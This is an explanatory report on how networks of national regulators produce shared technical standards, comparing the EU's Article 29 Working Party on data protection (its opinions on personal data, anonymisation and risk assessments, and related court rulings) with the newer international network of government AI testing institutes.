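# How networks of national regulators produce shared technical standards for AI

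## What regulator networks are, and the two compared here

A regulator network is a standing group of national agencies that deal with one another directly and agree on common texts without a binding treaty. Bank supervisors, securities regulators, insurance supervisors and environmental enforcers each have one. The members are agencies rather than states, so a country's foreign ministry may have little to do with the meetings. These networks mostly produce guidance, meaning published texts that explain how to apply a rule or a test but have no legal force of their own.

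The best-documented regulator network is the Article 29 Working Party, in which the European Union's data protection authorities met from 1996 to 2018. These authorities are independent national agencies that investigate and penalize breaches of data protection law. A much younger group of government institutes that test advanced AI models published its first joint guidance in July 2026. Whether the institutes can settle technical questions about AI, as the privacy authorities did for personal data, depends partly on what kind of body each group is.

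Other international bodies also write rules and tests, but they are set up differently. States create a treaty body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, by ratifying a text that binds them in international law. The agency's inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the government concerned has signed an agreement to let them in. An EU agency gets its powers from EU legislation and has its own staff, budget and legal personality. Some EU agencies also decide individual cases. The EU's aviation safety agency, for example, certifies new aircraft designs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body whose members are national standards organisations, some of them private. Experts, many from industry, draft its standards, and companies follow them by choice unless a law or contract requires it.

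The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which dates from 1974, is one of the clearest examples of a regulator network. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and its *Charter* states that it has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. Even this example is not clear-cut. Scholars used to remark that such groups lacked even a headquarters, but the committee now has a secretariat in Basel, staffed mainly by people on loan from its members.

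### The idea of transgovernmental networks

In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the name "transgovernmental relations" to direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and heads of government do not closely steer. Interest lapsed in the 1980s and revived with the financial regulators of the 1990s, according to *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*, by the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter (2003). Slaughter had become the idea's best-known advocate with a 1997 essay, *The Real New World Order*, which argued that the state was surviving but separating into parts that work with their counterparts abroad. In a later book, Slaughter (2004) sorted the effects of such networks into compliance, cooperation and the convergence of national rules. The book cited the legal scholar Kal Raustiala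 for the view that convergence often makes formal agreements possible afterwards, which would mean that networks can lead to treaties as well as replace them.

Informal networks of regulators often stand in for formal global institutions. Pierre-Hugues Verdier points out in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* that attempts at a global competition regime have failed since the Havana Charter of the 1940s, and that national regulators, not a global authority, supervise international banks. Regulators built informal networks to fill these gaps. Governments as a whole have also moved towards informal cooperation. Manulak and Snidal count more than 140 informal intergovernmental organisations in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, up from 27 in 1990, while the number of formal ones rose only from 320 to 340.

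Critics usually complain that regulator networks are technocratic. As *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (Slaughter 2004) describes their argument, officials who share a profession and meet out of public view come to treat political trade-offs as neutral expert choices. Critics also complain that strong countries use networks to exercise power over weak ones, either by excluding them or by admitting them and shaping what they do. Both complaints apply to AI. For example, deciding how capable a model may become before it needs extra safeguards looks technical, but it also means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

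### Three steps from a text to a consequence

In this report, a shared technical standard is a common definition, test, threshold or procedure that several national bodies apply. A document that ten agencies have signed but none of them uses is not a shared standard.

Getting from a meeting room to a standard with some effect on companies takes three steps, and accounts of international cooperation often run them together:

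1. The members agree a text.
2. The members use the text in their own work.
3. Somebody attaches consequences to it, so that a company that fails the test stands to lose something, such as money, a licence or a contract.

The Basel Committee's members agree on standards by consensus. On joining, they commit to putting the standards into practice at home by a set date and to undergoing reviews that check whether they have. A standard affects a bank only once the bank's own country has written it into national rules. Although the committee itself could not compel banks to hold more capital, its 1988 standards on how much they must hold had, by Slaughter's account, a sharp effect on the availability of credit in the world's most important economies.

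Success at one step is weak evidence that the next will succeed. A text can be easy to agree on because it commits nobody to anything. In that case, disagreement surfaces later, when an agency has to change its own practice or a company has to pay.

### The Article 29 Working Party

The EU created the Working Party in Article 29 of its Data Protection Directive (Directive 95/46/EC) of October 1995. A directive is an EU law that sets goals that member states must meet by writing their own national laws. This one left room for 15 different versions of privacy law, and part of the Working Party's job was to keep them from diverging.

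Each member state sent a representative of its data protection authority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also sent a representative, as did the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions once it existed. The group could decide by a simple majority of the authorities' representatives. The Commission had no vote but supplied the secretariat. The members elected a chair for a renewable two-year term. The Working Party grew with the EU, which had 27 member states by 2007.

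Article 30 set out its tasks. It examined questions about how the national laws worked in practice, "in order to contribute to the uniform application of such measures". It gave the Commission opinions on the level of data protection inside the EU and in other countries, advised on changes to the law, and assessed EU-wide codes of conduct. It could also issue recommendations on its own initiative about anything to do with personal data, which in practice gave it broad scope. The Commission did not have to follow any of this advice, but it did have to report publicly on how it had responded.

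The Working Party consisted of independent authorities and, in law, had "exclusively consultative powers" (Gutwirth and Poullet, 2008, *The contribution of the article 29 working party*). The same Directive also set up the Article 31 committee, which was made up of government representatives and shared in decisions. Gutwirth and Poullet knew of no EU body similar to the Working Party for consumer or environmental protection, and they half-jokingly described it as a privacy lobby at the heart of the European institutions. It issued more than 120 opinions, recommendations and resolutions in roughly its first decade, but they suspected that the informal exchanges between people who met about four times a year mattered even more.

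The Working Party could not bind anyone, but nearly all its members could act against companies in their own countries. Article 28 of the Directive required every state to give its authority powers to investigate, including access to the data in question, and effective powers to intervene, such as ordering a company to erase data or banning a use of data temporarily or permanently. An authority also had to be able to go to court or bring a violation to a court's attention, and it had to hear complaints from any member of the public. Companies could appeal against its decisions, and its powers stopped at the national border.

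The Working Party fits the definition of a regulator network because its members were agencies and its texts did not bind them. It was a less typical network, though, because EU legislation founded it, whereas financial regulators largely organised themselves, and because its members all applied national versions of one law. In May 2018 the European Data Protection Board, which can bind national authorities in some disputes, replaced it.

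### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit that the British government hosted. TIME reported that the institutes were meant to give each government the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models itself.

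Governments planned a network at the next summit, in Seoul, where a group of them issued a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the final member instead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November with a mission statement in which the members called themselves "technical organisations". The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France was therefore represented both separately and through the EU, while China was not a member.

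In December 2025 the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would coordinate it. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the membership had not changed by July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the same ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany may want to join, as its government formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

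### Evaluations, dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Three terms recur in the institutes' work, and each has a rough everyday counterpart.

An *evaluation* is a set of tasks given to an AI model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. A driving test evaluates a person in a similar way. The examiner sets certain manoeuvres and scores them by fixed rules, so a pass in one town means about the same as a pass in another. For a language model, the tasks might be several hundred questions on virology, or a practice computer system to break into. Many evaluations are automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian government, describes this as scoring each item by a repeatable method without direct human judgement. Often a second language model does the marking. AI evaluation is not yet as standardised as a driving test. When NIST,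 the US standards agency that houses the American institute, sought comments on draft testing practices in early 2026, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could contribute to severe harm, such as help in making a biological weapon. The same ability may also have legitimate uses. The term refers to what a model can do, even if it usually doesn't do it, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the capability if somebody can persuade it to help. The governments at the 2023 summit named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern.

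A *capability threshold* is a stated level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or a government requires extra safeguards. A similar threshold in Europe is 3.5 tonnes, the weight above which a vehicle generally requires a lorry licence. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because everyone weighs vehicles in the same way. AI developers already use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists a model's closeness to them among the factors that should decide what outside assessment it gets. But two institutes cannot share a threshold, even if they word it identically, until they agree on how to measure the capability.

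### Comparing regulators with bodies that mostly do not regulate

Most of the institutes are not regulators. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is the clear exception, since it enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. Slaughter classes regulatory networks as one kind of "government network", and the institutes fit that broader category better.

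That is a serious objection to comparing them with the Working Party, whose members had powers under Article 28, but it applies mainly to the third step. The first step is much the same for both groups. Specialist agencies from different countries try to agree on a text that none of them has to obey. The second step is also similar, since each institute, like each privacy authority, decides for itself whether to work by the common text. The Australian government published the network's July 2026 guidance at home within days of its completion, which is an early sign of uptake, at least on paper. If the Working Party's influence came mostly from its members' powers, the comparison should show which parts of its method could work without them.

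The pressure to cooperate is also similar. Personal data crossed borders while the authorities' powers did not, and AI models now cross borders in the same way. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, the participating governments accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

The harder difference to overcome may be that the ten institutes have no common statute in which "dangerous capability" appears. The privacy authorities argued over the meaning of words that already bound every company in the EU through national legislation, such as the "adequate level of protection" that another country had to offer before Europeans' data could go there. Under the Directive, the authorities had to judge adequacy "in the light of all the circumstances". That test was vague, but it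 gave them all the same phrase to interpret and a legal reason to settle what it meant.

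## How the Article 29 Working Party turned legal terms into technical tests

The authorities had to make several of the Directive's terms usable, including "adequacy". "Personal data" mattered more, because data protection law applies only to information that meets that definition. The Directive defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It is hard to tell from this definition whether the value of a house is personal data, or whether a table of hospital records without names is. The Working Party answered such questions in published opinions, and over the years it developed a routine for writing them.

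### How the Working Party wrote an opinion

Topics came from the Commission, which could ask for an opinion at any time, and from the authorities themselves. The Article 29 Working Party's *Work programme 2010* (2010) attributed the choice of topics to "the priorities as indicated by the members". It covered two years and listed several terms to interpret, including "purpose limitation", the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. The opinion on purpose limitation came out in 2013, so a topic could wait three years. According to Gutwirth and Poullet, the chair set the priorities and drew up each agenda with the Commission's secretariat.

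The Working Party took up some topics because national practices had diverged. In 2003 the Commission found serious differences in how member states interpreted the Directive. It could have started legal proceedings against some of them, but according to Gutwirth and Poullet, it preferred to let the authorities work out a common interpretation.

The plenary, the meeting of all the members, then mandated a subgroup of specialists to write a draft. In April 2018, for example, it told the technology subgroup to work towards an opinion on video surveillance, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Article 29 Working Party update on GDPR implementation* (2018). One or more authorities acted as rapporteur, meaning that their staff wrote the draft and revised it as colleagues commented. The Board (EDPB) has kept this division of labour, and its *Rules of Procedure* (2022) have separate articles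 on subgroups, their coordinators and rapporteurs. The Working Party had no office or budget of its own, and although the Commission had no vote, Gutwirth and Poullet found that its staff and certain members quite often prepared documents together.

A finished draft went to the plenary. An archive kept by CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, lists five plenaries in 2007. Only two of that year's first seven opinions carry the date of a plenary, so the members must have approved the other five between meetings, presumably in writing. They adopted most texts by consensus, although they could have used a majority vote. Consensus probably helped afterwards, since an authority that had agreed to a text could not easily disown it at home. It also meant that the wording had to suit authorities with different national laws.

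Outsiders had little part in this work. The Working Party ran some online consultations, including one in 2005 on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, but few people replied. Gutwirth and Poullet regretted that it had made no significant effort to work with businesses, trade unions or consumer groups, which they attributed partly to its limited resources.

### What makes information "personal"

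The Article 29 Working Party adopted *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* on 20 June 2007 in response to what its members called "some uncertainty and some diversity in practice". They split the Directive's definition into four elements ("any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable" and "natural person") and worked through each with numbered examples. Most of the examples were lightly edited real cases from the national authorities.

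The members read "any information" broadly. The information need not be true, and opinions count, so a bank's note that a customer is a reliable borrower is personal data. A girl's drawing of her family, made during a psychiatric test in a custody case, is also personal data because it reveals something about her state of mind and perhaps about how her parents behave. The parents may therefore have a right to see it. "Natural person" means a human being rather than a company.

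"Relating to" was harder, because much information is about things in the first place. Here the Working Party built a test from three alternatives:

- **Content:** the information is about the person, as a medical result is about the patient.
- **Purpose:** somebody uses the information, or is likely to, in order to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence their behaviour.
- **Result:** using the information is likely to affect the person's rights or interests, even if nobody intends it to. The effect can be small. It is enough that the person may be treated differently from others.

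A "yes" on any one test is enough. The value of a house is not personal data when it only illustrates price levels in a district, but it becomes personal data when the tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. A taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to each customer is collecting information about cars and does not aim to evaluate its drivers. But the same data would show whether a driver speeds or takes long breaks, so under the "result" test they also relate to the driver.

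Part of the test came from a 2005 paper on RFID tags, in which the Working Party wrote that data relate to a person if they refer to the person's identity, characteristics or behaviour, or if somebody uses them to determine how to treat or evaluate that person. The 2007 opinion separated these ideas and added the "result" test. A practical advantage of a standing group was that members could generalise wording they had already accepted for one technology.

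"Identifiable" needed a limit, since with enough effort somebody might identify almost anyone. The Directive's preamble refers to "all the means likely reasonably to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by anyone else. The Working Party concluded that a purely hypothetical possibility of identification was not enough. Its list of factors to weigh included cost, the purpose of the processing, what the controller stands to gain, the risk of a leak and how long the data will be kept. A company that will delete the data after a month need only consider the techniques available that month, but one that keeps them for ten years has to allow for what may be possible in the ninth year.

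One objection to such a wide definition of personal data is that it extends data protection law to nearly everything. The Working Party's members anticipated this and warned against overstretching the rules. They kept the definition wide and looked for flexibility in the duties that follow from it, many of which depend on what is necessary or fair in a given case. This is a reasonable position for regulators who want to keep their options open, but it is harder for companies, which have to work out their duties case by case.

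### How the courts treated the test

The English Court of Appeal had already taken a much narrower view in *Durant v Financial Services Authority* (2003). Michael Durant had lost a legal dispute with Barclays Bank and wanted to see the papers on how Britain's financial regulator had handled his complaint about the bank. The court held that a mention of somebody in a document does not necessarily make it that person's data. It suggested asking whether the information is biographical in a significant sense, and whether it focuses on the person rather than on some other person, transaction or event. The court found that the papers about Durant's complaint met neither test.

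The Working Party wrote in a 2007 opinion that data need not "focus" on someone to relate to them, which reads like a reply to the English judges. The British lawyer Stewart Room thought the opinion contained nothing new for experienced European practitioners but was "a landmark publication" from the UK's perspective (Room, 2007). Hart (2007), in *Personal concepts*, warned that British organisations could face heavier duties if the courts followed the opinion.

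Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) belonged to the Working Party but also had to follow the Court of Appeal. Its guidance after *Durant* was much narrower than the 2007 opinion, according to *Personal Data*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law. The ICO then wrote new guidance, and a later version of it, *Determining what is personal data* (2012), "draws on Opinion 4/2007" and applies its concepts "in a UK context". Under this guidance, officials asked the two *Durant* questions only when it was unclear whether the information was about the person. The Court of Appeal endorsed that approach in *Edem v Information Commissioner* in 2014, so the Working Party's broad reading reached English law seven years after the opinion, through a national regulator's guidance.

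The EU Court of Justice, whose reading of the Directive bound every member state, at first seemed to reject the Working Party's test. In *YS* (July 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memo in which a case officer explained how the law applied to them. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in the memo were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, which an applicant cannot do with a legal analysis. Under the Working Party's test, the analysis should have counted as personal data, because the officer writes it to decide how to treat the applicant.

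The law professor Douwe Korff objected that the ruling "runs directly counter" to the 2007 opinion and would seriously limit data protection as a whole. The Court had pointed to separate EU rules on access to official documents. Korff (2014) replied that those rules covered only public bodies, while the Directive also applied to companies, and that people would have no other way to see what a company had written about them.

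Three years later the Court took a position much closer to the Working Party's. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Irish data protection authority refused to take up his complaint because it did not generally regard exam scripts as personal data. In *Nowak* (December 2017), the Court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its "content, purpose or effect". Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways, because they reflected what he knew, the examiners used them to judge his ability, and the outcome could affect his chances of entering the profession. The examiners' comments were his personal data too. The Court added that information does not stop being personal data just because treating it as such would give the person rights of access and correction, which is hard to reconcile with its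 reasoning in *YS*.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* cite *Nowak* and the 2007 opinion side by side and note only that the Working Party wrote "result" where the Court wrote "effect". The test is now law because the Court adopted it. Until then, even a member of the Working Party could reach a different answer, as the Irish authority did in Nowak's case three years after the members agreed on the opinion.

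### When data stop being personal

If nobody can identify the people behind the data, the data are anonymous and data protection law no longer applies. A hospital or a phone company can then share them freely, so organisations have a strong interest in knowing when they have done enough to make data anonymous.

In April 2014 the Working Party tried to give them a technical answer. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) sets out three risks to test for:

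- **Singling out:** somebody can isolate the records that identify one individual.
- **Linkability:** somebody can connect two records about the same person or group of people, whether in one database or two.
- **Inference:** somebody can deduce, "with significant probability", the value of one attribute from the values of others.

The Working Party's members had good reasons to look beyond names. Netflix had published more than 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers, after removing the names and slightly altering the scores. Researchers showed that eight ratings, with dates accurate to within 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of the customers' records. In a study of 1.5 million people's mobile phone locations, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

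One popular remedy is *k-anonymity*. The holder of the data makes details such as birth dates and postcodes less precise until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The Working Party illustrated its weakness with a small medical table, in which the last digits of the postcodes are missing. It has five records:

| Record | Postcode | Sex | Born | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750* | male | 1957 | heart attack |
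| B | 750* | male | 1957 | cholesterol problem |
| C | 750* | male | 1957 | cholesterol problem |
| D | 750* | male | 1964 | heart attack |
| E | 750* | male | 1964 | heart attack |

The table has two groups, one of three men and one of two, so k is 2. Suppose you know that your neighbour, born in 1964, is in the table. You cannot tell whether record D or record E is his, so you cannot single him out. But both records give the same diagnosis, so you know that he had a heart attack. A neighbour born in 1957 has more protection, because you would know only that the odds are two to one that his diagnosis is cholesterol.

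A larger k doesn't prevent this if everyone in the group has the same illness. A refinement called *l-diversity* requires at least l different diagnoses in each group. The Working Party showed how that can also fail, with a table in which ten of the eleven men born in 1964 had a heart attack and one had a cholesterol problem. The group has two diagnoses, but a guess of "heart attack" is right 91% of the time. A further refinement, *t-closeness*, makes the mix of diagnoses in each group resemble the mix in the whole table. In the Working Party's table, 11 of the 15 men had a heart attack, so the guess would still be right about 73% of the time for anyone known to be in it.

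The Working Party rated seven techniques against the three risks and concluded that each "fails to meet with certainty" the criteria. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, failed on all three risks. K-anonymity removed only the risk of singling out. In differential privacy, the holder keeps the data and adds random noise to its answers to questions about them. This technique did best because the Working Party judged that each risk "may not" remain.

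### The charge that the test demanded zero risk

According to the 2014 opinion, effective anonymisation "prevents all parties" from singling people out, linking their records or inferring any information from the data, and the result should be as permanent as erasure. The lawyers van Quathem and Cooper called this standard very high. In *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, El Emam and Álvarez (2015) asked whether the opinion's main recommendations were feasible and matched what specialists already did.

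The inference criterion deserved most of the criticism. People publish data so that others can learn from them, and no useful data could pass the test if every inference about a person counted as a failure. For example, a table showing that smokers tend to develop lung disease lets anyone infer something about a particular smoker, even one who was never in the table.

The Working Party also had to decide whose ability to identify people mattered. It wrote in 2014 that if a company hands over records of individual journeys without names but keeps the raw data, the records remain personal data "for any party". To avoid this, the company would have to delete the originals and release only totals, such as how many more passengers travel on Mondays than on Tuesdays. The Working Party had been less strict in 2007, when it gave the example of doctors who send coded patient records to a drug company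 and keep the names to themselves. An authority could decide that the company had no reasonable means of identifying the patients, even though the doctors did.

The 2014 text was itself inconsistent. A few paragraphs after the journey example, the Working Party accepted that an outside recipient need not worry about data protection law if it cannot identify anyone. It also allowed for data that fail one of the criteria, saying the holder should then thoroughly evaluate the risk of identification. The critics were therefore right about the headline standard but less so about the document as a whole. A footnote may explain some of the inconsistency, since the text had to accommodate different national laws. French law treated data as personal however hard it was to identify the person, while under German and Slovenian law it depended on whether identification would take a disproportionate effort.

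Lawyers argued for the next decade about which approach was right. In *Bridging Policy, Regulation and Practice*, Hu, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2017) tried to reconcile the opinion with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in May 2018. The Court had already ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or would take so much effort that the risk of identification is insignificant. The Board used similar wording for AI models in December 2024, when it said that a developer can call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of somebody extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

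### What the Court decided in *EDPS v SRB*

The case that largely settled the argument began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and passed comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Some of these shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

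The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The same file can be personal data for the sender, who has the key, and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people, because that duty applied when it collected the comments. The data were personal for the SRB at that moment, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could later identify anyone from them.

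The judgment rejects the idea that data remain personal for every party as long as somebody holds the originals, and is much closer to the Working Party's 2007 example of the drug company. The disagreement continued, though. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) report in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that people interpreted the judgment differently and found it hard to apply.

The Board was already working on a new text, and in the spring of 2026 it created a "sprint team" to finish it by the summer, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The Board adopted a draft on 7 July and invited comments until 30 October. The final version should replace the 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

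The EDPB kept the three criteria of the old test under the names No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. But the likelihood of identification now has to be "insignificant in reality" rather than zero, and a company judges it separately for each intended recipient. A company that finds this too complicated can ignore the differences between recipients and assume the worst case. It may then treat some anonymous data as personal, which limits what it can do with the data but keeps it within the law.

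The draft's biggest correction is to the inference test. Under the draft, an inference shows that data are personal only if it concerns a particular person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. The Board gives the example of a bank that learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and then marks a new applicant as high risk. The applicant is not in the records, so the inference does not show that the records are personal data.

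To test whether an inference depends on a person's data, the Board suggests removing that person's records from the original data, running the same anonymisation again and checking whether the inference still works. In the medical table, removing one of the two men born in 1964 would leave the other in a group of one. With k set at 2, the process would have to delete the remaining record or merge it with the older men's. If it merged them, two of the four men in the new group would have had a heart attack, and your certainty that your neighbour had one would fall to 50%. The original inference therefore depended on his record, so the table fails the test.

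The draft is still cautious in places. A contractual promise not to identify people is not enough by itself to make data anonymous. The draft also says a company should not rely on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. The law can be a sufficient barrier, but not if there is concrete evidence that somebody is likely to break it. If the recipient may pass the data on to a third party who could identify the people in it, the data can count as personal for all the parties. The Board does not require companies that found their data anonymous under the 2014 opinion to repeat the assessment.

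### The Commission's proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing its own version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the amended definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. This goes further than the Court did, and it conflicts with the Board's view of data that somebody may pass on. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations, which would move part of the work described here from the regulators to the Commission.

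In February 2026, the Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it went well beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Civil society groups also objected. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata (2026) called much of their response politically understandable but "legally poor", and argued that if anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council both agree to it, and the Board's July draft still uses the existing definition.

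### Counting towards "high risk"

Whether data are personal is in principle a yes-or-no question, but other GDPR terms are a matter of degree. Before an organisation starts any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. The law gives a few examples of high risk but no general test.

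The Article 29 Working Party (2017) adopted draft guidelines on this in April 2017, known as WP 248, and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft had ten criteria. The final version of October 2017 dropped one, the transfer of data outside the EU, which left nine:

1. evaluation or scoring of people, including profiling
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. systematic monitoring
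4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. processing on a large scale
6. matching or combining of datasets
7. data about vulnerable people
8. innovative use of technology
9. processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

Processing that meets two of the criteria will usually need an assessment. Sometimes a single criterion is enough, and an organisation whose processing meets two can still conclude that the risk is not high if it documents its reasons.

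One of the Working Party's own examples is a company that monitors what its employees do at their computers and online. The monitoring is systematic, so it meets the third criterion. It also meets the seventh, because employees depend on their employer and can't easily refuse, which makes them vulnerable in this context. Because it meets two criteria, the company needs an assessment. If it used the logs to rank its staff, it would also meet the first criterion. An online magazine that emails the same daily digest to all its subscribers may be processing data on a large scale, but it meets no other criterion and normally needs no assessment.

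Counting criteria is crude because it gives a new gadget the same weight as a database of medical histories, and "large scale" has no numerical threshold. But it is quicker and more consistent than applying the definition of personal data. Two officials in different countries who count the criteria for the same company will usually get the same answer.

The authorities diverged again when they turned the criteria into lists. The GDPR requires each national authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment. By September 2018, 22 authorities had submitted drafts to the Board, covering 260 types of processing in total. Biometric data, such as fingerprints used to identify people, were a typical point of disagreement. Britain's draft required an assessment for any processing of such data, while some other lists left them out.

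The Board adopted 22 opinions that month, one for each list, judging the lists against the Working Party's criteria. It asked authorities to correct differences that could give people unequal protection, but did not try to impose a single European list. It also asked them to state that their lists built on the 2017 guidelines and were not exhaustive. In the Board's view, biometric or genetic data should require an assessment only in combination with at least one other criterion. Authorities with stricter lists had to relax them, and those that had left out either type of data had to add it. The ICO rewrote its entry accordingly.

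## How the Working Party's advice became enforcement

The ICO rewrote its list in 2018 because the GDPR required authorities to take the utmost account of the Board's opinions. Members of the Working Party had no such duty to follow its opinions, and it had no power over companies. Its advice still reached companies because national authorities applied it at home, the Commission wrote parts of it into binding decisions, and courts adopted some of its reasoning. Companies also sometimes changed their practices before anyone ordered them to.

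### The routes from advice to effect

The Working Party's advice became enforcement most directly through its own members, the national regulators, and fines were a small part of their work. CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2013* (2014), the annual report of the French authority, records about 5,600 complaints that year. In 99% of the complaints CNIL dealt with, letters were enough to make the organisation comply. CNIL also carried out 414 inspections and issued 57 formal notices, which order an organisation to comply by a deadline. Only 14 cases reached the panel that can impose sanctions. Officials writing these letters needed a settled view of what the law required. A Working Party opinion gave them one that a company could not easily dismiss as a single country's odd interpretation.

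The members could also share the work. Multinational companies complained that national rules on sending data out of Europe differed, and they wanted to deal with one office. The Working Party agreed to have a single authority handle each application for binding corporate rules, the internal privacy codes that let a group of companies move data between its branches. Gutwirth and Poullet note that companies had the same problem with contracts but got no such help. By the end of 2013, the French authority was reporting that rules had been approved for a fiftieth international group.

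The Working Party's advice could become law through the Commission. The Directive let the Commission approve standard contracts for sending personal data abroad, and national authorities then had to accept them. The Working Party gave its opinion on the first draft contract in January 2001, and the Commission adopted the contract in June. The Working Party gave its opinion on a second contract, for data sent to outside processors, in September, and the Commission adopted it in December.

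Gutwirth and Poullet call the Commission both the Working Party's "first ally" and its "first enemy". The Commission and the Working Party worked closely on how to apply the Directive, but they fell out when the Commission had made a political bargain with another government. The best example is Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which American companies could receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. CIPIL lists five Working Party opinions on it between May 1999 and May 2000. The Commission approved the arrangement in July 2000, over the Working Party's objections.

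The European Parliament was a more sympathetic ally. It cited the Working Party's opinions in its disputes with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, but this did not guarantee that the Working Party's advice would prevail. Parliament challenged an agreement to give American authorities the records of airline passengers, and in May 2006 the EU Court annulled the Commission decision behind it because public security fell outside the Directive. The judgment therefore did not endorse the Working Party's criticism. In the other large dispute, Parliament quoted the Working Party but still passed a law requiring phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications.

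The Working Party had more success with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In September 1999 it recommended that the Charter include a right to data protection, separate from the older right to privacy. Article 8 of the Charter, proclaimed in 2000, contains that right and requires an independent authority to oversee it. The Charter later became binding, so the members had helped to make authorities like their own a requirement of EU law. Gutwirth and Poullet count Article 8 as the group's first major achievement and give much of the credit to Stefano Rodotà, its chairman at the time.

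The Working Party's opinions took effect more slowly through the courts, because judges did not have to defer to them. The definition of personal data in *Nowak* came ten years after the Working Party's definition. Companies could respond faster. In January 2003 the Working Party adopted a paper on online sign-in services, and the next day it announced that Microsoft had agreed to change one of them, .NET Passport, after discussions with the group.

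Scholars differ on why the Working Party was influential. Gutwirth and Poullet stress its alliances and its efforts to become more visible, while the political scientist Abraham Newman gives more weight to its members' powers. In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008), Newman argues that the authorities were political actors in their own right, who had helped to bring about the Directive. Several could stop data from leaving the country under national laws from the 1970s and 1980s, and they used this power. In 1989, for example, the French authority made Fiat's French subsidiary sign a contract with its parent company before sending staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law. Such interventions gave companies and the Commission a reason to want common European rules.

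The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different outcomes for a similar group whose members had no powers. If the Working Party's influence came mainly from alliances, such a group might be nearly as influential. On Newman's account, it would have much less to bargain with. The Working Party's dealings with particular companies give some evidence on this, provided one asks in each case what the authority or company would have done without a common text.

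### Health insurers and SWIFT

The members adopted a declaration on enforcement in November 2004, in which they committed to joint investigations. They chose private health insurers for the first one. In 2006 authorities across the EU asked insurers in their own countries the same set of questions about how they handled customers' data, and the Working Party published its evaluation in June 2007.

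The common plan probably explains why so many authorities questioned the same industry at the same time. The effect on the insurers is much less clear, because the exercise mainly collected comparable information and led to no prominent sanction that would show what the authorities were prepared to do with the answers.

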